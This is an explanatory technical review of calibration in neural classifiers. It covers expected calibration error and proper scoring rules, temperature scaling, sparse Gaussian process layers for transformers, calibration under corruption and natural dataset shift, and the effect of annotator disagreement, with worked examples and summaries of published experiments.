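# Sparse Gaussian processes for calibrating transformer predictions, and the limits of post-hoc calibration

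## Confidence, calibration and Gaussian processes: the background

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, ships and trucks. A neural network classifier returns a probability for every class, and the highest of these is its confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. A model that gets only 60 right is overconfident at that level, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident.

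The agreement between confidence and accuracy matters wherever someone acts on the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a hospital that hands a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. If the network is overconfident, some cases that a doctor should see never reach one. The paper also showed how common overconfidence had become. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

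Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, are often overconfident. There are two broad remedies. Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained network's probabilities without changing the network itself, using labelled examples kept out of training. The other remedy builds a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, into the network. The GP gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean, and the variance grows for inputs unlike the training data.

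### Measuring calibration

The usual measure starts by sorting a model's predictions into bins by confidence. Within each bin, one compares the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

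Suppose a model makes twenty predictions, ten at confidence 0.9 and ten at 0.6. Seven of the first ten are right and six of the second ten. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, which many papers write as 10%. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, recommends the MCE for risk-averse applications, because an average can hide one bad bin.

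A low ECE does not make a model useful. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that ignores its input and gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero, because its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right a tenth of the time. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) calls such predictions "perfectly calibrated but uninformative". A highly confident model can have a similar problem. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a model that is right 97% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, although its confidence does not help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong. So one has to read the ECE alongside accuracy and a score that rewards informative probabilities.

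The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is such a score. It is the average, over the test examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer:

NLL = −(1/N) × sum over examples of log p(true class)

Lower scores are better. The model that gives every class 0.1 scores log 10, or 2.30, while one that gives the true class 0.9 every time scores 0.11. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A probability of 0.01 on the true class adds 4.6 to the sum, and 0.0001 adds 9.2. Ovadia and colleagues list this as a drawback because a few extreme probabilities can dominate the comparison between two models.

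The Brier score replaces the logarithm with a square. For each example it takes the squared difference between the predicted probability of a class and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) and averages over the K classes:

Brier = (1/K) × sum over classes of (predicted probability − truth)²

No single term can exceed 1, so the penalty for a confident mistake is bounded. Some papers don't divide by K, which makes their scores K times larger, so one should check this before comparing two tables.

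The NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by predicting the true probabilities. The ECE and accuracy lack this property. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a network can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, where the test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the test NLL rose. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

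The ECE's other weakness is its use of bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes in its definitions. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Confidence is off by 0.10 in both groups, yet average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they hold fewer examples, so their measured accuracy is noisier. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the binned ECE as a biased estimate whose error depends strongly on the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Valdenegro-Toro mentions the square root of the number of test examples as a rule of thumb,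 which would give 100 bins for a test set of 10,000, but adds that no number is best. A difference of half a percentage point in ECE between two methods evaluated with different bins is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### Temperature scaling

The most popular form of post-hoc calibration adjusts one number. Before a classifier produces probabilities it produces logits, one score z for each class, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T first:

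p = softmax(z/T)

With two classes and logits (2, 0), the top class gets a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. At T = 2 the logits become (1, 0) and the confidence drops to 0.73. At T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. As T grows, the probabilities approach equality, and as T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top class. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

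To choose T, one runs the trained network once on a held-out set of labelled examples and picks the T that gives the lowest NLL, keeping the network's weights fixed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem because the loss is convex in 1/T, with a single minimum provided that the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If the model makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, so the procedure makes the model as confident as possible. This is a real danger with a small held-out set, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any T below 1 as a simple guard.

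For the twenty predictions in the ECE example, assuming two classes, a temperature of about 2.4 gives the lowest NLL. It lowers the confidence of 0.9 to 0.71, close to the 70% of answers that were right, but it also lowers the 0.6 to 0.54, although the 0.6 was already calibrated. The ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.035 and the NLL from 0.72 to 0.65. Because the same temperature applies to every input, it can improve calibration on average while making some well-calibrated predictions worse.

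On real networks this drawback is usually small. Guo and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. They also tried matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights on the logits. It raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5%, because so many parameters overfit a small held-out set. Temperature scaling didn't help a model that was already well calibrated on Reuters news articles, where the ECE went from 0.85% to 0.91%. Fitting the temperature took a fraction of a second.

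All of these results depend on the training, held-out and test data coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly. A temperature T fitted on clean photographs may not calibrate predictions on blurred ones.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. It is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The "temperature" that users of language models set by hand works by the same formula, but it controls how random the generated text is and is not usually fitted to labelled data.

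### Gaussian processes

Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so two inputs with the same logits get the same confidence, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. A Gaussian process's prediction takes into account how far the input is from the training data.

In a Gaussian process, a function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. For example, Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, predict a signal's value at time 2 from its known values at times 0, 1 and 2.5. They assume that the four values have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, in which values at nearby times have a high covariance and values at distant times a low one. The rules for Gaussians then give the answer exactly. The best guess is a weighted sum of the known values, with weight 0.74 on the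 value at 2.5, 0.33 on the one at 1, and −0.10 on the one at 0. The variance of the guess is 0.30, down from 1 without the data.

The kernel k(x, x′) supplies the covariances. It is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and so how strongly the process ties their outputs together. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

where s² is the variance of the function before any data and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Given N training inputs with noisy outputs y, the prediction at a new input x has

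mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here K is the N × N table of kernel values between training inputs, k without arguments is the list of kernel values between the new input and each training input, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. The variance formula takes the uncertainty before any data and subtracts the part that the training inputs account for. If the new input is unlike all of them, k is close to zero and the formula subtracts almost nothing.

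Suppose a Gaussian process has a single training input at 0 with an output of 1, an RBF kernel with s² = 1 and a length scale of 1, and a noise variance of 0.1. The variance at distance d from that input is then 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1, which increases with d.

| Distance from the observation | Kernel value | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

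The process has almost no variance at the observation itself. At distance 3, the observation has almost no effect, so the mean is back near zero and the variance near 1.

In a classifier, the function values serve as logits, and variance in a logit lowers confidence. A gap of 2 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.88. If instead the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average is still 2, but the two resulting probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74. Far from the data, the mean gap also shrinks towards zero, which lowers confidence further.

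With the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance depends only on the positions of the inputs, not on the outputs y, so surprising labels do not change it. The kernel also determines which inputs count as far from the training data. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so in practice the kernel usually compares features computed by a neural network, and is then called a deep kernel. If the network maps a strange image to the features of a familiar one, the variance stays low and gives no warning that the image is strange.

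### Inducing points and the evidence lower bound

These formulas are hard to use directly on large datasets because they require the inverse of K + σ²I. Computing it takes a number of steps proportional to N³, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Storing the matrix takes N² numbers. Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. For a dataset of that size, the matrix has about two billion entries, and N³ is about 9 × 10¹³.

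Sparse Gaussian processes get around this with inducing points: a small number M of learned inputs whose function values stand in for the whole training set. In the variational version, which Waxman and colleagues credit to Michalis Titsias in 2009, those M function values u have a Gaussian distribution of their own, with a mean m and a covariance S that training adjusts. The prior stays as it was, and the approximation enters only in the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) treats this as the main difference from earlier sparse methods, which altered the prior. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, give the resulting prediction in a form equivalent to

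mean = cᵀ C⁻¹ m

variance = k(x, x) + cᵀ C⁻¹ (S − C) C⁻¹ c

where C is the M × M table of kernel values between inducing points and c is the list of kernel values between the new input and each inducing point. Only C needs inverting. The cost drops from N³ to NM² + M³, and with 45,000 examples and 100 inducing points that is roughly 200,000 times less, leaving constant factors aside.

Training has to find m, S, the positions of the inducing points and the settings of the kernel. The natural target would be the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the approximate posterior and the exact one. Nobody can compute that directly, because it contains the exact posterior. But the log-probability of the data splits into two parts:

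log p(y) = ELBO + KL(approximate posterior ‖ exact posterior)

For a given kernel and noise level the left side is a constant, and a KL divergence is never negative. The first part is therefore a lower bound on log p(y), hence its name, the evidence lower bound, and raising it pushes the divergence down by the same amount. For a sparse GP it is

ELBO = E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The first term is the average log-probability of the training labels under function values f from the approximate posterior, which rewards a good fit. The second penalises moving q(u), the fitted distribution of the inducing values, away from p(u), their distribution before any data. With class labels the first term has no exact formula, so Chen and Li estimate it from random samples. Waxman and colleagues credit James Hensman, Nicolò Fusi and Neil Lawrence with making the method practical for large datasets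 in 2013 by optimising the bound on small batches of data with gradient descent, as in ordinary neural network training.

The accuracy of the variance depends on where the inducing points are. In the one-observation example, a single inducing point at 0 reproduces the exact answer at every distance. If the point is fixed at distance 1 instead, the best available fit underestimates the variance there, giving 0.21 where the exact value is 0.67, and overestimates it at the observation, giving 0.71 where the exact value is 0.09. Training would move this point back towards 0, but with thousands of inputs and a few dozen inducing points, some of this distortion is likely to remain. *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) improves on the bound from 2009. Ovadia and colleagues explored scalable Gaussian processes for their 2019 comparison but found them hard to train at scale,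 both on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on an advertising dataset with 37 million examples.

### Noisy labels and missing data

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when an input has no clear answer, for example because a photograph is too blurred or human annotators disagree about the label. More examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when an input has a clear answer but the model has had too little data to learn it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with one picture of a cat and a hundred of dogs. The trained model does poorly on cats, and more pictures of cats would fix this.

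A Gaussian process in principle separates uncertainty due to lack of data from uncertainty due to noisy labels. In the one-observation example, the variance of 0.09 at the observed point comes from lack of data, and the noise variance of 0.1 comes from the labels. Ten observations at the same point would reduce the 0.09 to about 0.01 but leave the noise variance at 0.1. A single softmax probability combines the two kinds of uncertainty, so 0.5 can mean either an evenly ambiguous picture or an unfamiliar one. The calibration metrics measure only this combined probability.

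The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can shrink supposedly irreducible noise, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says that the distinction often depends on the chosen class of models. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs an example that fits neither category. The uncertainty is not noise, and no amount of further data from the same source removes it, but a single observation of another kind does. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use each term for several distinct quantities, some of which are poor estimates of what they are supposed to measure. A Gaussian process layer's variance reflects lack of data as its particular kernel represents it, so whether it improves confidence on real inputs must be tested.

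### Attention, and where the Gaussian process goes

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. Attention is the step in which the tokens exchange information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe it with three vectors per token, all of them learned projections of the token's current representation: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key measures how relevant the second token is to the first. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output for the first token is the average of all the values under those weights. With queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V (this K is unrelated to the kernel table), and d as the length of a key,

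attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

If a token's scaled scores against two keys are 2 and 0, its output is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original model), joins their outputs, and stacks many of these blocks. In a classifier, a last layer converts the result into logits, the only numbers that temperature scaling rescales.

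The two natural places for a Gaussian process (GP) in a transformer are the last layer, which it can replace, and the attention blocks, where a kernel-weighted sum of values has the same form as a GP mean. In the second design, each block produces a variance along with its output and passes that uncertainty to the next block through random samples.

Putting a Gaussian process inside attention changes both the model and its training, so it is not post-hoc calibration. Kernel values replace the softmax weights, and the variance adds its own parameters. Chen and Li train the whole network by maximising an evidence lower bound, and Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) do the same with a different approximation in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*. The method cannot be added to a finished transformer in a fraction of a second, and accuracy may go up or down. A temperature can still be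 fitted to the GP model afterwards, so a fair test of what the Gaussian process contributes would apply temperature scaling to both the GP model and the standard transformer.

### Test data and rival methods

The claim behind Gaussian process layers concerns unfamiliar inputs, so testing them on ordinary held-out images is not enough. The standard benchmark for unfamiliar inputs is CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released with a larger ImageNet version in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It corrupts the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, simulated weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five severities. The labels stay the same, so accuracy, ECE and NLL can still be measured as the images get worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corrupted images only for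 testing and discouraged training on them.

Averages over CIFAR-10-C are not always comparable, because papers use different numbers of corruption types. The main benchmark has 15, and there are four extra ones. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts all 19, while Ovadia and colleagues used 16. Corruption is also a mild shift, since a blurred truck is still a truck. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also tested their CIFAR-10 models on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Calibration has no meaning on such inputs, but one can check whether the model's uncertainty is higher on them than on familiar images. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

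Three other methods appear in most of the comparisons. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time, repeats the prediction several times and averages the probabilities. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately from different random starting points and averages their probabilities, which takes several times as much computation as using one network. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained network, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves steeply, and averages predictions over that distribution.

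## Temperature scaling when the data change

If a hospital replaces its scanner or a camera lens gets dirty, the old temperature may be wrong for the new images. Fitting a new temperature requires new labelled examples, which are usually scarce just after a change. Even with plenty of labels, temperature scaling is limited because it uses only the logits.

### Two images with the same logits

Suppose a two-class network gives the same logits to a clean photograph and a blurred one, and that it correctly classifies 90% of clean photographs with these logits but only 60% of blurred ones. Any function of the logits gives both photographs the same confidence. A confidence of 0.9 is 30 percentage points too high for the blurred photographs, and 0.6 is 30 points too low for the clean ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a confidence of 0.75 gives the lowest NLL, but it is 15 points off for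 both.

If a share s of the photographs is blurred, the best compromise is 0.9 − 0.3s. Calibrating on clean photographs alone gives 0.9. Calibrating on an even mix gives 0.75, which is too high again when 80% of the photographs are blurred and the accuracy is 66%.

More flexible methods have the same problem if they take only the logits as input. These include matrix scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function from predicted confidence to observed accuracy), and methods that compute a separate temperature for each image from its logits. More calibration data doesn't help either, because a function can't return two values for the same input.

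On the even mix the two errors cancel, so the ECE is zero. The failure does show up in the NLL, which is 0.56 for the compromise and would be 0.50 if each kind of photograph got its own correct confidence. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the same pattern on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. They treated each combination of 15 corruptions and five severities as a separate domain, added the clean images to make 76 domains, and fitted one temperature for a ResNet-50 on all of them together. Calibration was much worse on the individual domains than on the pooled data.

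How much this limit matters in practice depends on how often clean and corrupted images share logits. Corruption often shrinks the gap between the top logits. The softmax then already lowers the confidence, and a suitable function of the logits could be roughly right for both kinds of image. So the argument rules out a perfect correction wherever logits coincide, but only experiments can show how large the remaining error is.

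Temperature scaling also cannot change which class the network predicts. If blur reduces a network's accuracy from 95% to 60%, the best temperature brings its average confidence to about 60%, but its accuracy remains 60%. A deep ensemble or a different way of training can change the predicted classes, which gives these methods an advantage on the NLL and the Brier score, since both depend on accuracy as well as calibration.

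### Early results on corrupted images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, calibrated them on clean held-out images, and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test sets (16 corruptions at five severities). Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under light corruption. The ECE rose markedly as the corruption grew, but temperature scaling still did much better than no correction. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles tended to do better still, and ensembles of ten networks did best under heavy corruption. Networks with twice as many filters showed no such gain, so capacity alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage, most of which was already present with five networks.

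On one dataset for predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave the model a worse Brier score under a simulated shift than it had without correction. The experimenters simulated the shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

The 2019 study also tested several methods that represent uncertainty only in the last layer. On shifted images, last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference (which learns a distribution over that layer's weights) did worse than the plain network. A variational Gaussian process on the last layer, with 100 inducing points per class, did no better than either. Adding a Gaussian process was therefore not enough to solve the problem, although later designs differ from this one.

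If the problem is that the calibration set contains only clean images, one can add corrupted ones. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues did this with Gaussian noise in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021). They perturbed each held-out image at one of ten noise levels, spaced so that the network's accuracy fell in even steps down to chance, and fitted the usual post-hoc methods to these noisy images. They tested on changes absent from the calibration set: rotations, shears and zooms for CIFAR-10, and the standard corruptions for ImageNet.

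For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the ECE averaged over all test shifts was 0.323 without correction, 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.053 with the temperature fitted on noisy images. Fitting on noisy images gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling for nine of the eleven networks. The two exceptions were on ImageNet, where the ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093 for VGG19 and barely changed for ResNet-50 (0.049 and 0.050).

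On clean ImageNet images, the new temperature left the model about as badly calibrated as no correction at all, as one would expect from a compromise between clean and noisy data. Isotonic regression fitted on the same noisy images kept the model well calibrated on clean images and also improved calibration under shift. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single parameter is too few to cover every level of shift. If they are right, temperature scaling fails partly because it is too simple, and the logits do carry some information about whether an image is corrupted. Isotonic regression can reorder the classes, but on ImageNet it changed the accuracy only slightly.

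### Natural shifts

Artificial corruptions are convenient because their severity can be increased in steps, but a new scanner or country changes images in other ways. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration on eight tasks with shifts that arise in practice. Three are medical tasks with new scanners or patient populations: breast density in mammograms, disease in chest X-rays, and diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. A fourth uses tissue slides from hospitals with different staining procedures. The other four use ordinary pictures, including camera-trap photographs from new locations and a dataset where models train on photographs and are tested on sketches, paintings and clip art. The tasks have between 2 and 345 classes. The team trained 420 models and combined five training losses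 with ten post-hoc calibrators. Six architectures, including a vision transformer, started from random weights.

Two of the training losses discourage confidence directly. Label smoothing spreads a little of the right class's target probability equally across all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the right class gets a target of 0.955 and each of the others 0.005. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the loss that rewards spread-out predictions. Without post-hoc correction, training with both gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. Neither technique was as consistent alone. On the two datasets with unfamiliar subgroups of familiar classes, training with both halved the ECE relative to the standard loss.

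With a post-hoc calibrator, though, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that people who calibrate after training don't need a special loss. The combined loss is for those who want to skip post-hoc calibration.

For single models, the largest gain came from adding photographs of textures unrelated to the task to the calibration set. Each texture image gets an equal target probability for every class, and the calibrator is then fitted as usual. Across the datasets, calibrators fitted with texture images had better ECE and Brier scores under shift than those fitted without them, and the difference was statistically significant. The improvement held for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures.

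The resemblance matters little for temperature scaling because the texture images raise the temperature for all inputs alike. Suppose a two-class model gives every image a confidence of 0.88 and is right 88% of the time, so the best temperature is 1. We then add texture images, with a target of 0.5, amounting to a tenth of the original calibration set. If the model gives them a confidence of 0.88 too, the average target falls to (0.88 + 0.05)/1.1, or about 0.845, and the best temperature rises to 1.17. Every later prediction then has a confidence of about 0.845. If accuracy under shift is 75%, overconfidence falls from 13 points to about 10, while on familiar data the model becomes about 3.5 points underconfident. The higher temperature helps under shift because most networks are overconfident there.

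The experiments show the same trade-off. Calibrators that used texture images sometimes had a substantially higher ECE on familiar data, and calibration on familiar data was in tension with calibration on shifted data for five of the eight datasets. The number of texture images controls the balance. The team chose about 10% of the calibration set after comparing results on familiar and shifted test data, and found that the ideal share varied between datasets. A new task may need a different share, which can't be found directly without labels for shifted data.

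Methods designed for shift did less well than their earlier results on corrupted images had suggested. Energy-based calibration computes a temperature for each image from the energy of its logits, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. It uses the texture images by design, while the methods it is usually compared with do not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave temperature scaling the same textures, it did at least as well, and no calibrator with textures differed significantly from another. So the advantage seems to come from the extra images, and the energy formula seems to add little. This fits the same-logits argument, since the energy is a function of the logits.

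Density-aware calibration uses information beyond the logits. It adjusts an image's temperature according to the distance between the image's internal features and those of its nearest neighbours, so it can in principle tell apart two images with the same logits. It improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, made it worse on the tissue slides with some calibrators, and had little effect on several other datasets. Gaussian process layers also depend on distances between features, so they may have the same problem. For the distances to help, they must track how accurate the model is, and here they did so only on some tasks.

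The starting weights mattered more than the choice of calibrator. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned image encoders from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. Whichever calibrator they used, these classifiers were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. Comparing the same transformer architecture with and without DINOv2's pretraining ruled out size as the cause and suggested that it was the pretraining. Among networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Post-hoc calibration still helped after fine-tuning, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data, on six of the eight datasets.

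Ensembles of three models improved calibration on familiar and shifted data with every calibrator. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave lower calibration error under shift, while fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions gave lower error on familiar data for most datasets. Textures often made ensembles worse, in contrast to their effect on single models. This is probably because averaging networks that disagree already lowers confidence, and a higher temperature then makes the ensemble underconfident. The best overall results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

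### Models that start out underconfident

A higher temperature helps under shift if the model is already overconfident, as most were when Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling. Some newer image models are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer) with three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, from 2022 and 2023), which have extensive pretraining and heavier regularisation. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the newer models were more accurate but systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer.

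Temperature scaling corrects this easily on familiar data. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. For an underconfident model, the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises confidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding such temperatures as a safeguard when the calibration set is small, but that would have left ConvNeXt's ECE unchanged.

Hekler and colleagues then tested all six on ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions. The uncorrected ECE of the older models rose with severity, as in the 2019 study, but that of the newer models fell. Shift lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so the two move closer together in a model that starts out underconfident. Suppose a model's average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 86%. If corruption lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 11, both end up at 66%.

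The same arithmetic shows how post-hoc calibration can make a model's calibration worse. A temperature below 1 raises this model's average confidence on clean images to 86%. On corrupted images, it raises confidence above the 66% accuracy, so a model that corruption had accidentally calibrated becomes overconfident. EVA behaved this way. Post-hoc calibration improved the newer models on clean images and under mild corruption, but its benefit shrank quickly as severity increased. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Every other post-hoc method in the comparison also worsened EVA's calibration at both levels.

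Two sets of real photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new images gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Before correction, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Temperature scaling and the competing calibration methods improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and they worsened EVA's on both. They still improved the calibration of ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A. The selection of images puts ResNet at a disadvantage on ImageNet-A, so the difference between older and newer models there probably overstates the progress.

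On clean ImageNet, two more flexible calibrators, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves (splines), beat temperature scaling for every architecture. Their advantage shrank as corruption grew, and at severity 5 temperature scaling was better for the Vision Transformer. A flexible curve fits the relation between confidence and accuracy on the calibration data more closely, but a shift changes that relation. This seems to conflict with the 2021 result, where isotonic regression did well under shift, but there the calibration set already contained perturbed images.

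Even after calibration, the newer models had lower ECE under severe shift than the older models, so these results are not a reason to leave the newer models uncorrected. But under shift, a temperature-scaled baseline can be worse than the same network without any correction, so comparisons, including those in papers on Gaussian processes, should report both.

The favourable behaviour under shift did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and BEiT on ultrasound, chest X-ray, skin and retinal images. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. When they corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every model, including the newer ones. They take this as evidence that robustness on ImageNet comes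 from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data rather than from the architecture. This agrees with the result for foundation models above, and it means that a good result on ImageNet-C does not reliably predict how a model will behave in a clinic.

### When the annotators disagree

In all of these experiments each image has one right label, but annotators often disagree, and datasets usually record only the majority's choice. If 70 of 100 people give one answer and 30 another, the dataset records the first as correct. A model that always predicts the majority's answer on such items counts as right every time, so raising its confidence towards 1 lowers the NLL, even though a randomly chosen annotator would agree with it only 70% of the time.

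Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much worse a model predicts the distribution of human votes when it is calibrated on single labels. The study uses two datasets with many votes per item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of its sentence pairs, which come from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. Each judgment says whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature on held-out examples with single labels and another on the vote shares for half of the test set. Dogah then calculated the difference between the two temperatures' Brier scores against the vote shares on the other half.

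The temperature fitted on single labels did worse in all nine configurations. On images the difference was only 0.002 for an 18-layer ResNet and 0.003 for ResNets with 50 and 101 layers. On text it was much larger, as these averages over three training runs show.

| Source of the sentence pairs | Model | Accuracy | Brier, fitted on single labels | Brier, fitted on vote shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
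| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.748 | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| SNLI | BERT-base | 0.712 | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| SNLI | BERT-large | 0.534 | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.053 |
| MNLI | DistilBERT | 0.501 | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.134 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 0.531 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| MNLI | BERT-large | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.074 |

The temperature that best fit the vote shares was always higher, by about 30% for the ResNets and by more than 100% for the language models. Isotonic regression gave similar overall results, so the problem is not limited to temperature scaling.

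Dogah also concludes that the penalty grows with model size for the ResNets and on the SNLI pairs, but the evidence is weak. On the MNLI pairs the order is reversed, which Dogah attributes to low accuracy (50% to 53% on a three-way choice). But BERT-large is also right only 53% of the time on the SNLI pairs, far below the much smaller DistilBERT, so the same objection applies to the SNLI result. Among the ResNets, the increase is only about 0.001. The largest model has 340 million parameters, and Dogah makes no claim about bigger ones.

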